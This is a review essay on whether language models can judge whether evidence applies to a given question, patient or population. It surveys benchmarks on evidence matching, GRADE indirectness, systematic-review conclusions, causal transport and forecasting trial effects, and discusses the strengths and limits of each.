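In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) block the first shortcut by repeating the evidence word for word and changing only the question. Suppose researchers compare schools that adopted a programme with schools that didn't, and the two groups had followed similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics beforehand. Those trends support the comparison if the question is about sixth-grade mathematics, but they are not evidence for or against it if the question is about ninth-grade mathematics.

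A model has to choose one of four labels for each question:

- Favors: the evidence supports the condition in question.
- Challenges: the evidence counts against it.
- Unresolved: the evidence addresses the question but is too weak or ambiguous to settle it.
- Wrong Target: the evidence may be perfectly good, but it is about something else.

The last two are easy to confuse but need different responses. More data of the same kind might settle an unresolved question, but more data on sixth-graders won't show how ninth-graders' scores were changing.

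The benchmark has 49 pairs. In each, the evidence favors or challenges one target and is labeled Wrong Target for the other. One pair concerns letters that remind randomly chosen households to install a smart meter. Researchers can use the letters to estimate how a meter affects electricity use, provided that the letters affect use only through the meters. But the letters also contained tips on saving energy, and households that couldn't install a meter still cut their use by 4.6 percent. That figure challenges the assumption if the concern is the tips, but it is Wrong Target if the concern is that the letters led landlords to renovate.

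Kong and Li count a pair as correct only if both labels are right, so a model that gives the same verdict twice gets no credit. The questions have reasonably clear answers, since two people working separately each got both labels right in 45 of the 49 pairs.

Kong and Li used small versions of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, with 7 to 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They did not have the models write out any reasoning. At the end of the prompt, they recorded each model's hidden state, a list of a few thousand numbers that the model computes before it produces its first word. They then trained a simple classifier on 144 separate examples to predict the label from those numbers.

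| Method | Pairs recovered, out of 49 |
|---|---|
| Classifier on Qwen2.5's hidden state | 21 |
| Classifier on Qwen3's hidden state | 21 |
| Classifier on Llama 3.1's hidden state | 18 |
| Classifier on Qwen2.5's scores for the four answers | 8 |
| Qwen2.5's highest-scoring answer | 4 |
| Best classifier using only the text of the prompt | 4 |

A different classifier setting, chosen on the training examples, raised Qwen3's figure to 29. The classifier for Qwen2.5 recovered no pairs when the prompt left out the evidence. It still recovered 21 pairs when its training examples included none of the type of problem it was tested on, so what it learned was not specific to one type of problem.

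The classifier that used Qwen2.5's hidden states got 21 pairs right, which is still under half, and the one that used its answer scores got 8. Both learned what the labels mean from the same 144 labelled examples. The model had no such help when its own answers got four pairs right, so comparing 21 with 8 is fairer than comparing 21 with four, which may overstate how much the model "knows" but doesn't say. Kong and Li also point out that finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model uses it when it answers.

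These findings are weak evidence about the leading models of late 2026, which are far larger and can reason at length before answering. The paired design would work just as well with those models' written answers.

The benchmark also provides little evidence about external validity. A change of population is one of the 28 ways in which the pairs differ, but Kong and Li don't report how many pairs use it. None of the nine types of problem is about whether a result applies to other people. Most concern internal validity, such as whether dropout has spoiled a randomized comparison or whether an instrument like the reminder letters is strong enough to use.

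Someone could write pairs for external validity in the same way. The sotrovimab trials, for example, support giving the drug to patients with earlier Covid-19 variants but not to patients with omicron. But the label Wrong Target would fit such pairs badly, because a mismatch between populations is usually a matter of degree. Trials in adults are often useful evidence about children. A model that learned to answer Wrong Target whenever the population changed would discard indirect evidence, as some guideline panels do. A fair test would therefore need some pairs in which the population changes but the verdict should stay the same.

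### Grades that measure quality, not fit

The second shortcut, rating the study and ignoring the question, is harder to detect because medical evidence grades reflect both the study and how well it fits the question. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, tested 22 downloadable models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters on 20,611 one-sentence medical claims, each with an evidence grade of high, moderate, low or very low. As in Kong and Li's study, a classifier predicted each claim's grade from the models' hidden states, and the models were also prompted for a grade.

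Tayebi Arasteh reports the classifier's performance as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the chance that, when scoring claims for a given grade, the classifier gives a random claim with that grade a higher score than a random claim without it. Guessing gives 50 percent and perfect sorting gives 100. Averaged over the four grades, the median AUROC for the 22 models was 71.8 percent. The grades that the models stated had a median accuracy of 22.2 percent, compared with 25 percent for picking one of the four grades at random. The median accuracy excludes six models that gave no usable grades.

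The hidden states seem to hold something that the answers lack, but Tayebi Arasteh concludes that this signal is largely lexical, meaning that it comes from the vocabulary of the claims. A classifier that only counted words and fragments of words did better than the hidden states, with an AUROC of 78.9, and combining the two made it worse. The signal also failed to carry over between the three grading systems that the claims came from. A classifier trained on two of them scored 52.0 on the third, about what guessing would give.

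The gap in accuracy looks less impressive once the mix of grades is taken into account. The classifier was right about 47 percent of the time, some 25 points better than the stated grades. But 1,501 of the 3,093 test claims had the grade "low", so answering "low" every time would have been right 48.5 percent of the time. The classifier could learn from its training examples how common each grade was, and the models had no way to know. (AUROC doesn't reward this kind of guessing, so there is still some signal in the hidden states.)

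The answer key is a bigger problem. About 96 percent of its grades come from Trialstreamer, an automatically maintained database that scores trials for risk of bias. Tayebi Arasteh ranked the trials by that score and called the top band moderate, the middle band low and the bottom band very low. The models were given one sentence about a trial's findings, which seems too little for anybody to work out the trial's band. The models' stated grades matched the key poorly, but this is weak evidence that models cannot grade a study they have read.

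Some models can rate study quality fairly well. In *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, GPT-5's overall risk-of-bias ratings were close to human ratings, with a kappa of about 0.8. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Two older models, o3-mini and GPT-3.5, had kappas between 0.42 and 0.50.

Neither study tested whether models can match evidence to a particular patient or decision. The claims came without one, and risk of bias is a property of the trial itself. A model could grade every trial's quality correctly and still miss, for example, that the surgeons in ACAS, the carotid surgery trial, differed from ordinary surgeons.

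### Reaching the conclusions that reviewers reached

Systematic reviews provide a more demanding test because reviewers have already judged what a set of studies shows about a stated question. *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) introduces MedEvidence, a set of 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. Each question concerns whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same with one treatment compared with another. The model receives the studies on which the review based its answer, as abstracts or full articles, and chooses from "higher", "lower", "no difference", "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data".

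The best of 25 models, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers on 62.4 percent of questions, and GPT-4.1 matched them on 60.4 percent. Clinicians working under time limits did better, but none reached 75 percent. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

Many of the errors come from combining studies badly. One question was whether more people survive when untrained bystanders give continuous chest compressions than when they pause for rescue breaths. None of the three trials found a significant difference, so the model's answer was "no difference". The reviewers had pooled the trials and found better survival with continuous compressions (risk ratio 1.21, interval 1.01 to 1.46). In another case, one study found no significant difference in a complication of HIV treatment and another found a higher risk. The model's answer was "higher", but the reviewers called the effect uncertain because there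 were few cases and the people diagnosing them knew which treatment each patient had received.

Such questions hardly test matching, because the reviewers had already chosen the relevant studies. The exceptions are the "insufficient data" questions, for which Polzak and colleagues supplied studies that tested the right treatment against the wrong comparison, or that made the right comparison but did not measure the outcome. A model can answer these correctly only by detecting the mismatch. On average, models did slightly worse on them than on questions where the answer was "higher" or "lower", and they did worst where the reviewers were uncertain. Detecting a wrong comparison or a missing outcome was therefore not their main weakness, but these questions don't show whether models would detect that a study had the wrong patients.

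Polzak and colleagues also argue that models lack scepticism towards poor evidence. Accuracy fell as the reviewers' certainty fell, and a prompt that told models to summarize each study's design and population and grade the evidence didn't change the pattern. DeepSeek V3 was right on 92 percent of questions where every study supported the correct answer, and on 41 percent where none did. This comparison needs some care because Polzak and colleagues used DeepSeek V3 itself to decide which answer each study supported. For a question with only one study, the model's accuracy and its reading of that study are almost the same measurement.

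### When the model has to find the evidence

In practice, a model has to find the right studies itself. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four agents (models that can use tools over many steps) on 65 questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The agents searched two medical databases and wrote a structured answer to each question. Another model marked the answers against a list of criteria, such as the direction of the effect, its size, the GRADE certainty and the harms. All four agents were open-weight models running on a laptop, so the results don't describe the leading commercial systems.

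When the agents could find the review itself, their average scores ranged from 0.84 to 0.90 out of 1. On a subset of 40 questions, Gumus hid the review and everything published after the review's search date, and the scores fell to between 0.32 and 0.57.

The high scores mostly reflect finding the review and reporting it faithfully. Only 2.3 percent of answers from agents that had read the review failed (scored below 0.6), compared with 29.8 percent from agents that never found it. The low scores are also hard to interpret. In 43 of the 160 attempts without the review, the agent reached its message limit before answering, and doubling the limit on the affected questions raised two agents' scores by nearly 0.3. It may also be impossible to reconstruct a review's pooled estimate from the earlier literature, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

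When the review was available, the most common fault in agents' answers was wording that didn't match the certainty of the evidence. This occurred in 19 to 33 percent of attempts, depending on the agent, and the wording was too strong in 78 percent of the faulty answers. Typically an agent correctly reported that the certainty was low but then wrote that a treatment "makes little or no difference" instead of "may make", GRADE's wording for low certainty. Without the review, failed answers more often understated the certainty. Of 17 that Gumus had coded, ten did this and two overclaimed.

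The list of criteria includes one point for a caveat specific to the question, such as one about a subgroup, the dose, the comparison or applicability. That criterion counts only once a physician has confirmed it, and none had done so when Gumus published the results. An agent therefore gained no credit for noticing that the trials had enrolled the wrong kind of patient. A Claude model coded 60 transcripts and found "wrong population" to be the main failure in only one. This is little reassurance, because the questions came from the reviews and so already resembled the available trials.

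Judge models disagreed widely about when to penalize an answer for citing an irrelevant source in support, a problem that would affect any test of indirect evidence. The penalty is four points, more than an answer gains for the correct direction of effect. On the same set of answers, the main judge applied it to 1 percent, a second judge to 43 percent and a third to 5 percent, though the judges largely agreed on most other criteria. In 18 of the 29 cases where the main judge applied the penalty, the answer had described the source as indirect or as background, according to the judge's explanation. An agent that finds only adult trials for a question about children, and says so, is doing what GRADE recommends but would lose points under some judges. Gumus has left physicians to decide what the criterion should mean.

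### Tools that rate certainty

Reviewers using GRADE rate indirectness separately, so it should be possible to compare a model's ratings with those of experienced reviewers. Automated tools have mostly focused on other parts of GRADE. *Toward automating GRADE classification* describes one such tool, URSE.

In that 2025 paper, URSE gave the same final rating as human reviewers for 63.2 percent of 115 Cochrane reviews (kappa 0.44). It based its ratings on the number of participants, the risk of bias, the variation between studies (I²) and a score for the quality of the review. Its accuracy on these inputs ranged from 73 percent for risk of bias to 98 percent for review quality. None of the inputs measures indirectness, so URSE would give the same rating regardless of which people the decision was about.

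Another project, *A semi-automated approach facilitated the assessment of the certainty of evidence*, did include indirectness, but two people made that judgment, which is the hardest to automate. They rated each study and settled their disagreements by discussion. The software then applied decision rules to combine ratings into an overall certainty.

Śmietański, Zamkowski and Tyszka (2026) also tested a language model on the whole process in *Lessons Learned From AI-Assisted Guideline Generation in Parastomal Hernia Repair*. They gave GPT-5.1 nine questions from a European surgical guideline and 52 clinical papers. For each question, the model had to define the population, intervention, comparator and outcome (PICO), rate the certainty of the evidence and make a recommendation. It fully or almost fully agreed with the expert panel in six of nine areas. In the others, it tended to make a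 weak recommendation where the panel had thought the evidence too poor to make any. The agreement is not independent, because the model had been given the panel's guideline, though it was told not to simply copy it. The study compared the direction, strength and certainty of the recommendations, which doesn't show whether the model lowered its certainty for the right reasons.

None of these evaluations separately reports how well a model rates indirectness. An overall rating doesn't show this, because two reviewers may both rate the evidence "low", one because the trials were small and the other because they studied the wrong patients. Only the second concern would disappear if the question were about the patients in the trials.

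*Benchmarking Human-AI Collaboration for Common Evidence Appraisal Tools* (Woelfle, Hirt and colleagues, 2024) is the closest thing to a direct test, though its models are now long out of date. Five models rated 56 trials with PRECIS-2, a tool for describing how closely a trial resembles ordinary care on nine aspects, including who could join and where the treatment took place. On a scale simplified to three steps, the models agreed with the human consensus on 38 to 55 percent of ratings; picking at random would agree about a third of the time. Individual human raters agreed with the consensus 73 to 75 percent of the time, but they had an advantage because the consensus was based on their own ratings.

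GPT-3.5 did best and GPT-4 worst, though this may be due more to their different instructions than to the models. Woelfle and colleagues also paired a person with a model and kept only the ratings on which both agreed. These shared ratings were right 80 to 86 percent of the time, but a second person would still have had to settle more than 70 percent of the ratings.

A hospital needs to know whether a trial resembles its own care, but even perfect PRECIS-2 ratings would only show how closely the trial resembles ordinary care in general.

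### Being eligible is not the same as being covered

Researchers have done much more work on a task that sounds almost identical, which is deciding whether a patient can join a trial. One recent system is VERDICT, from *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026). It works in four steps:

1. A language model turns the trial's entry criteria into formal conditions, for example that the patient must have stage IV cancer.
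2. The model searches the patient's record for each condition and marks it as observed, filled in by a stated policy for missing data, or unresolved.
3. A solver, which is a program that checks logical conditions, works out whether the patient can satisfy all the criteria.
4. The solver finds the smallest set of facts that would have to change to reverse the decision.

The paper reports that VERDICT was more accurate than the systems it was compared with, on 552 patient–trial pairs from one benchmark and 363 from another. The solver applies the rules consistently, but the language model can still misread the trial's criteria or the patient's record.

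A trial's result may not apply to a patient who meets its entry criteria. A patient today could meet every entry criterion for ACAS but have a surgeon whom the trial would have rejected. Someone who would have qualified for an early beta-blocker trial will now usually have the blocked artery reopened as well.

A trial's result can still be relevant to patients who don't meet its eligibility criteria. Suppose a trial of a blood pressure drug excluded everyone over 75. A 78-year-old could not have joined, but the relative effect is probably similar under GRADE's default assumption, and the absolute benefit could be larger because the patient's baseline risk is higher. Researchers often exclude people for reasons such as safety and convenience, not because they expect the drug to work differently. A model that dismissed the trial whenever a patient was ineligible would discard a good deal of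 useful information.

The two tasks also need different knowledge. Eligibility depends on written rules, so a solver can derive the answer once the rules and the patient's details are in a formal language. No trial report lists every fact that would change the treatment's effect, so someone has to supply the rest from biology, other trials or experience of how the treatment is delivered.

VERDICT's last step would still be worth borrowing. For the patient considering carotid surgery, the surgeon's complication rate is the fact that could change the advice. If a model identifies that rate as decisive, a tester can change it, keep the trial's results the same, and check whether the model's estimate changes by the right amount. The tester can also change the patient's country, which should not change the estimate.

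## Whether models can work out a transported effect from data and graphs

The school board in city B wants to know how many points tutoring would add there, and knowing that age matters is not enough to work this out. The board has the trial's results for each age group and its own school register. To help, a model has to turn what people know about the two cities into a causal diagram, decide whether the effect in city B can be determined from the diagram and the data, choose the right transport formula if it can, and then do the arithmetic.

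Drawing the diagram takes most of the judgement. The sID algorithm can then decide whether the result transports and produce the formula. *When Many Answers Are Valid, Voting Fails* (2026) makes the same point about the related task of choosing which variables to adjust for, which a graph algorithm can solve directly once it has the graph. A model that can run code could therefore use a program for much of the work, as long as it identifies which calculation the problem needs.

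### A benchmark with questions on external validity

Du, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning*, introduced CausalPitfalls, which seems to be the only causal benchmark with a category for external validity. They simulated 75 datasets from their own equations, so they knew the true effects. The benchmark has 15 challenges in six categories. Each challenge has five datasets and five versions of a question, ranging from very easy to very hard, with fewer hints in the harder versions. In one challenge, a drug appears to help patients overall but harms both the young and the old. The easiest version names the variable to adjust for, and the hardest only asks whether the treatment affects the outcome.

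Ten models answered in two ways. With direct prompting, they received the raw data and could not use code. With code, they saw the column names and ten rows of the data, wrote a Python program, and interpreted its output. GPT-4o marked the answers against a rubric that the models did not see. Three doctoral students in statistics also marked 150 answers, and on external validity their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 5 percent of the maximum mark.

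Scores for external validity ran from 4.05 to 44.48 percent with direct prompting and from 9.09 to 50.71 percent with code. OpenAI's o4-mini did best both ways. The category has four challenges:

| Challenge | What the data cover | Average of ten models: direct / code | o4-mini: direct / code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | An educational programme and test scores in two populations | 18% / 30% | 54% / 69% |
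| Temporal stability | Invitations and sign-ups in two periods | 18% / 35% | 63% / 65% |
| Contextual interaction | Drug doses and symptom relief at different severities | 11% / 36% | 32% / 51% |
| Domain shift | Drug doses, frailty and blood pressure in two age groups | 20% / 21% | 29% / 18% |

When Du and colleagues tested ten models with direct prompting, external validity was the worst category for only three. The five strongest models all did worst on counterfactual questions, which ask what would have happened under a different treatment. Four of those five did best on mediation, which concerns effects that work through an intermediate variable. o4-mini scored 58 percent on mediation and 19 percent on counterfactuals. These results contradict what Du and colleagues write in their summary, that all models struggled most on external validity and mediation.

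### What the scores measure

The population-shift challenge is like giving the school board data on pupils in both cities who have already had varying amounts of tutoring and taken the test. To earn full marks, a model must estimate the programme's effect in each population, compare the two, and explain what the comparison means for transferring the result. A city with such data could estimate the effect from its own pupils and would hardly need anyone else's trial. In GRADE's terms, the challenge tests for inconsistency rather than indirectness.

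The same is true of the challenge with two time periods. The contextual interaction challenge is about how severity changes a drug's effect within a single set of patients. Domain shift comes closest to a real transport problem, because the question is about a particular person, such as a 65-year-old, and models earn marks for requesting missing information. But the data already include outcomes for people aged 50 to 70. None of the four challenges tests whether a model can infer an effect in a population where nobody has measured the outcome.

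The rubric for population shift also omits the reason for the difference, which determines whether reweighting would work. In the simulation, the two populations follow equations with different parameters. If Du and colleagues had withheld the second population's outcomes, the correct answer might well have been that the effect cannot be determined from the data. The rubric omits adjustment for socioeconomic status too, even though in the simulation socioeconomic status affects both how much of the programme pupils receive and how they score.

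Some of the low marks probably have little to do with causal reasoning. With direct prompts, models had to estimate effects from hundreds of rows of raw data without a calculator. The rubrics also give marks for details such as measures of uncertainty and diagnostic checks, which the easy questions often specify but the hard ones may not. Across all 15 challenges, o4-mini's average with direct prompting fell from 61 percent on the easiest questions to 18 percent on the hardest, and some of that drop may come from questions that didn't specify everything the rubric rewarded.

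Using code raised the ten models' average score on external validity from 17 to 30 percent but made almost no difference to their score on domain shift. Most of the marks in the domain shift rubric are for explaining the analysis and asking for what is missing, and running a regression does neither.

A small side experiment in the same paper is more worrying for anyone who asks a model about a real place. Du and colleagues gave three models data showing that a drink was either good or bad for health, and named the drink either "HealthPlus" or "UltraSugar", which made four cases. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the drink by its name, whatever the data showed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called it beneficial in every case. All three models were therefore right half the time. A model could make the same mistake with city B if it judged the schools by their reputation instead of the data.

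All of these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so their scores are very weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

### Knowing whom an estimate describes

*CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, Tan and Syrgkanis, 2026) used real data and a newer model, GPT-5.3. Its 174 questions come from political science papers and three textbooks. For each, the model received a dataset and a description of the variables, and could run Python. It had to specify a research design, including which variables to control for, and then estimate the effect. It chose the right broad strategy for 81 percent of the questions but got every part of the specification right for only 38 percent. Its estimates were more accurate than that suggests, with a median error of 13.5 percent.

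One part of the specification, the causal quantity, matters for external validity because it defines which people the effect describes. In one example, researchers sent letters encouraging randomly chosen people to vote in November 2007, and the question is whether voting then made people more likely to vote again in January. The experiment can measure this effect only for people who voted because of a letter. Applying the estimate to people who would have voted anyway means extending it to a different group. GPT-5.3 named the right causal quantity for 75 percent of the questions.

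The 38 percent figure makes GPT-5.3 look worse than it was. In 24 cases, all from data on home visits to young children, it mistook an observational study for a randomized trial. Without those 24 questions, it chose the right strategy 94 percent of the time. Another 28 errors came from studies that compare cases just above and below a cutoff, such as candidates who narrowly won or lost. The model called the result a "local" average effect, while the answer key calls it "conditional". If the cutoff alone decides who is treated, as it does in an election, both names describe the same number. The 42 answers that left out necessary control variables are more concerning, since such omissions can bias the estimate.

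No question in this benchmark requires the model to carry an effect over to another population.

### When the data cannot settle the question

When researchers invent a causal world, they know the right answer and a model cannot have memorised it. An early example was CLadder, a 2023 benchmark of about 10,000 questions that combined small causal graphs with short stories. According to *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026), CLadder's prompts supplied the necessary probabilities. *Towards a Universal Causal Reasoner* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that some CLadder questions were ambiguous or lacked information needed for an answer.

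CausalDS, a test by Leban and colleagues, includes problems with missing information. A model reads a story, analyses a data table with code, and either estimates an effect or reports that the data cannot determine it. This is close to what a transport problem requires. The twelve models tested include some from late 2026. On the harder of two exams, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed 90 percent of the tasks with a simple right or wrong answer, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 85 percent. The older GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 passed 69 and 65 percent.

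Every model could reconstruct the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. The models differed much more in judging what they could conclude from it. Some answered nearly all the answerable questions correctly but abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones.

The models' most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect could be worked out when it could not, usually because the story contained an instrument, like the letters about smart meters. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate, and a hidden property of the soil affects both irrigation and erosion. Researchers can use the subsidy to estimate how irrigation affects erosion on the fields of farmers who respond to it, but estimating the average effect across all fields takes further assumptions. A model that skips them is assuming that those fields are like everyone else's, and whether they are is a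 question of external validity.

The models' 95 percent intervals were also too narrow. They contained the true effect less than 95 percent of the time, and three-quarters of those that missed it were centred close to it. A school board using such an interval could have a good central estimate and still wrongly rule out that tutoring costs more than it is worth.

Smaller models can be very poor at judging what a graph allows. Dai and colleagues asked GPT-5.4-mini 100 yes-or-no questions about this, and it got 36 right. Guessing would get about half right if the two answers were equally common, so the model may have favoured the wrong answer. But a model with only 4 billion parameters improved from 42 to 84 percent after training on similar questions.

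A model can also abstain for no good reason. In *CausalT5k*, a set of 5,147 written cases, Geng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) give a model credit for declining to endorse a claim only if it identifies the specific problem and the information that would resolve it, so "More research is needed" gets no credit. The set also includes sound studies, so a model that rejected every claim would do badly. This format would suit questions about transport, but none of the 18 types of case covers them. The nearest is selection bias, where the people studied do not represent the group the claim is about.

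*CausalNHANES* (Gao, Lin and Hu, 2026) included 20 scenarios in which the correct answer was that there is no causal relationship. All nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, failed at least one. This result is much too weak to support Gao and colleagues' conclusion that the models lack genuine causal reasoning, because a model that was right about 90 percent of such scenarios would answer all 20 correctly only about one time in eight.

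### When the model has to choose the experiments

*ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) requires models to collect their own data, unlike the tests described so far, which supply it. In one part of the benchmark, a system such as a greenhouse or a data centre is producing less than it used to. The model has 15 experiments to find out why and recommend a fix, with about 25 controls to choose from. An answer counts as a success if the fix recovers at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement and the model's causal explanation is mostly right. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 43 percent of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17 percent.

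In cases with an effect modifier, the treatment helps one subgroup and harms another, so the model has to recommend it only for those it helps. Astra found a working fix once in 18 attempts, and Sol and Opus 5.5 never did. The difficulty may lie in fixing two things at once rather than in handling effects that vary between groups. These cases also contain a second, unrelated fault, and the three models did almost as badly on cases with two faults and no subgroups (6, 0 and 2 percent). By contrast, they found a working fix in 72 to 78 percent of cases with surrogate outcomes.

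Models did far better when Chen and colleagues specified the causal question. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered all 50 of these questions correctly, and Opus 5.5 got 98 percent. Astra got only 62 percent, although it was the best at repairs. The way researchers arrange the task seems to explain part of Astra's low score. On a harder set of questions, it scored 77 percent when a single prompt covered the whole task and 41 percent when planning, analysis and interpretation had separate prompts. One poor score on a causal benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the skill.

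In *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), a model is given the results of several interventions on an invented system of on-off variables. It must write the rule for each variable, and Batzoglou then checks whether the rules predict the results of new interventions. GPT-5.4, working without tools, got everything right in 34 percent of problems when it was given the order in which the variables influence one another, and in 29 percent when it was not. A conventional search program scored 60 and 54 percent, respectively.

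The program usually found rules that reproduced all the data it had seen, but about four in ten of those solutions got at least one new intervention wrong. Several sets of rules fitted the same data, much as the tables for age and swimming certificates were identical in the tutoring example.

*Revisiting Causal Reasoning in Language Models through Controlled Synthetic Worlds* describes a related weakness. Models trained on synthetic worlds learned individual causal links but struggled to combine them into new chains. They handled shifted data if their training had included some examples of it.

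### Nobody seems to have tested selection diagrams

According to Du and colleagues, CLadder and three other early benchmarks had no questions about transport. None of the newer ones described here gives a model a selection diagram and asks whether a result can be carried over. ReplaySCM changes the intervention and ACED has subgroups, but neither asks a model to combine a trial from one population with data from another.

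Such questions can be simple. They could all use the table of swimming certificates and change only the diagram. Depending on the diagram, the model would have to reweight the trial, leave its figure unadjusted, or report that it cannot tell.

GPT-6 Astra would probably answer most textbook problems of this kind correctly if it could run code. Deciding whether a result transports is much like deciding whether an effect within one population can be determined from data, which Astra did well in CausalDS. I expect more mistakes from other models on the questions with no answer.

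Even a perfect score would not show that a model could do the hardest part of the board's problem, which is working out the causal graph without a description of it. The stories in CausalDS describe the graph, and Leban and colleagues checked that they match it, but someone deciding whether to use the Kenyan HIV programme in Rwanda had no such description. In ACED, Chen and colleagues assigned each control's causal role at random, so that knowledge of real greenhouses would be an unreliable guide.

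## Whether models can predict results in a new setting

If city B has to set its budget before anyone has the data for a transport formula, the school board can only ask for a forecast. Forecasting is a harder test than commentary because a forecast can be wrong. If a model forecasts that tutoring will add 3 points in city B, anyone can work out after a year how far off it was, whereas a warning that "results may be weaker where pupils are older" fits almost any outcome.

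A model can still get the number right without being able to do what the board needs. It may have read the result, which is recall. It may know what tutoring usually achieves and give that figure for any city, which is predicting an average effect. Or it may work out how much more tutoring will achieve in city B than in city A. Only this last ability, called transport, adds much for a board that has already read city A's trial.

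### How a high correlation can hide a lack of skill

Researchers often score forecasts by their correlation with the actual results. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect step, and 0 means no such relationship. Suppose both cities had tried four programmes, with these gains in points:

| Programme | City A | City B | Model's forecast for either city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text messages to parents | 2 | 0 | 1 |
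| Free summer books | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Smaller classes | 10 | 8 | 9 |
| Tutoring | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Across the eight results, the forecasts have a correlation of 0.98 with the actual gains, even though the model predicts the same gain in both cities for each programme. The correlation is high because the programmes differ from one another by far more than the cities do. A second model that gave city B's results for city A, and city A's for city B, would get every difference between the cities backwards and still have a correlation of 0.90.

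Testing whether a model beats the forecast that nothing changes is more informative, but it can still mislead. The first model forecasts the average of the two cities, so it misses by only 1 point each time in city B, while carrying over city A's results unchanged would miss by 2. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) describes the same limitation in pooled estimates from past studies, which treat every new site as an average one. A model shows skill at transport only if the difference it predicts between two places matches the actual difference.

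### Recalling the result

A model tested on forecasting published trials may have seen them in training. In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) measured this with 675 late-stage cancer trials. Four models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, estimated how likely each trial was to run to completion. Fezzi also showed them each trial's design without its title or registry number and asked whether they recognised it. Each model gave the exact registry number for between 43 and 69 percent of the trials.

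Given a completed trial and a stopped one, Claude ranked the completed trial higher 90 percent of the time (guessing would give 50). Fezzi then tried 136 trials that finished or stopped after GPT-5.5's training data ended. Claude's figure fell to 72 percent, and the other models scored as low as 57. Remembering outcomes from training data may not explain the whole drop, because all the older trials had posted their results and the newer ones did not have to. It also doesn't seem to explain Claude's lead over GPT-5.5, which was larger on trials that neither model could have seen than on trials that only Claude could have seen.

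A question can also include information that reveals the answer. For a stopped trial, the registry's enrolment figure counts only the patients who joined before the trial stopped. The ratio of that figure to planned enrolment predicted the outcome better than a conventional prediction program that used every field in the record, including the enrolment figure.

Fezzi's models predicted whether whole trials would finish, not what effects the treatments would have or where. The study is still a reason for caution about any forecast of a published result. For example, *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reported 78 percent accuracy on 276 experiments from well-known economics papers, many of which a model could have read. The paper breaks down the failures by topic but not by place, and ethnicity and social norms were among the hardest topics.

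### Predicting average effects

The best-known evidence that models can do more than recall comes from Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer in *Nature* in 2026. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 469 effects and 119,330 participants. They had GPT-4 read either the treatment text or the control text, then answer the survey questions as people of various backgrounds might. They took the difference between the treatment and control answers as the predicted effect.

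*This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier version of the work and reports a correlation of roughly 0.85 between GPT-4's predicted effects and the actual effects. GPT-4 was about as accurate as the pooled forecasts of people. The correlation stayed high for experiments that were unpublished when its training data ended, so recall cannot be the main explanation. In a second collection, made up of 15 megastudies (studies that test many treatments at once), the correlations were lower but similar to those of expert forecasters.

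Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, points out that GPT-4's predicted effects were about twice the size of the real ones. Correlation does not measure this kind of error. If a model's forecasts were all double the real effects, their correlation with the real effects would be 1, but a school board that relied on them would expect twice the actual benefit.

Bickley adds that GPT-4 did broadly well across demographic groups, with some advantage for white and Republican samples. But a model can be accurate within each group without correctly predicting which group will respond more. The 70 experiments were all American, so they don't test whether GPT-4 can predict differences between countries. They also offer little variation between samples to predict, because Coppock and colleagues found that survey experiments tend to give similar results in dissimilar samples.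 Comparing GPT-4 with the human forecasters it matched is useful, but that is different from comparing it with a forecast that an earlier result will hold.

Models may also predict effects where there are none. Hullman and colleagues describe a test in which Cui and colleagues used models to simulate the participants in 156 published experiments. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81 percent of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83 percent of the effects that were not significant in people. A model that predicts success for most treatments will score well when tested on treatments that worked, but it will not help city B identify a programme that succeeds in one place and fails in another.

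Simulated participants can be poor guides to the size of an effect even when the experiment is famous. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) had ten models, many of them small, simulate participants in 12 well-known studies of judgment and social behaviour. They tested each model with four ways of describing the participants, giving 40 combinations. The best combination scored 0.29 on a scale where 1 means the simulated effects match the published ones and 0 means they match no better than unrelated numbers would. The researchers compared each simulated effect with one published result, not with results from several places. These studies are in many textbooks, so knowing about an experiment evidently does not make a model answer as its participants did.

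### Forecasting economics trials

Asking a model to predict the effect directly may work better than asking it to simulate people. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models without internet access the plans economists had registered before running their studies, nearly all of which were randomized trials. The study used papers whose results first appeared in 2026 and tested each model only on results released after its training data ended. Vivalt also asked the models to report any results they recalled. They reported none from the papers used, though they recognised some from papers excluded because of earlier publicity.

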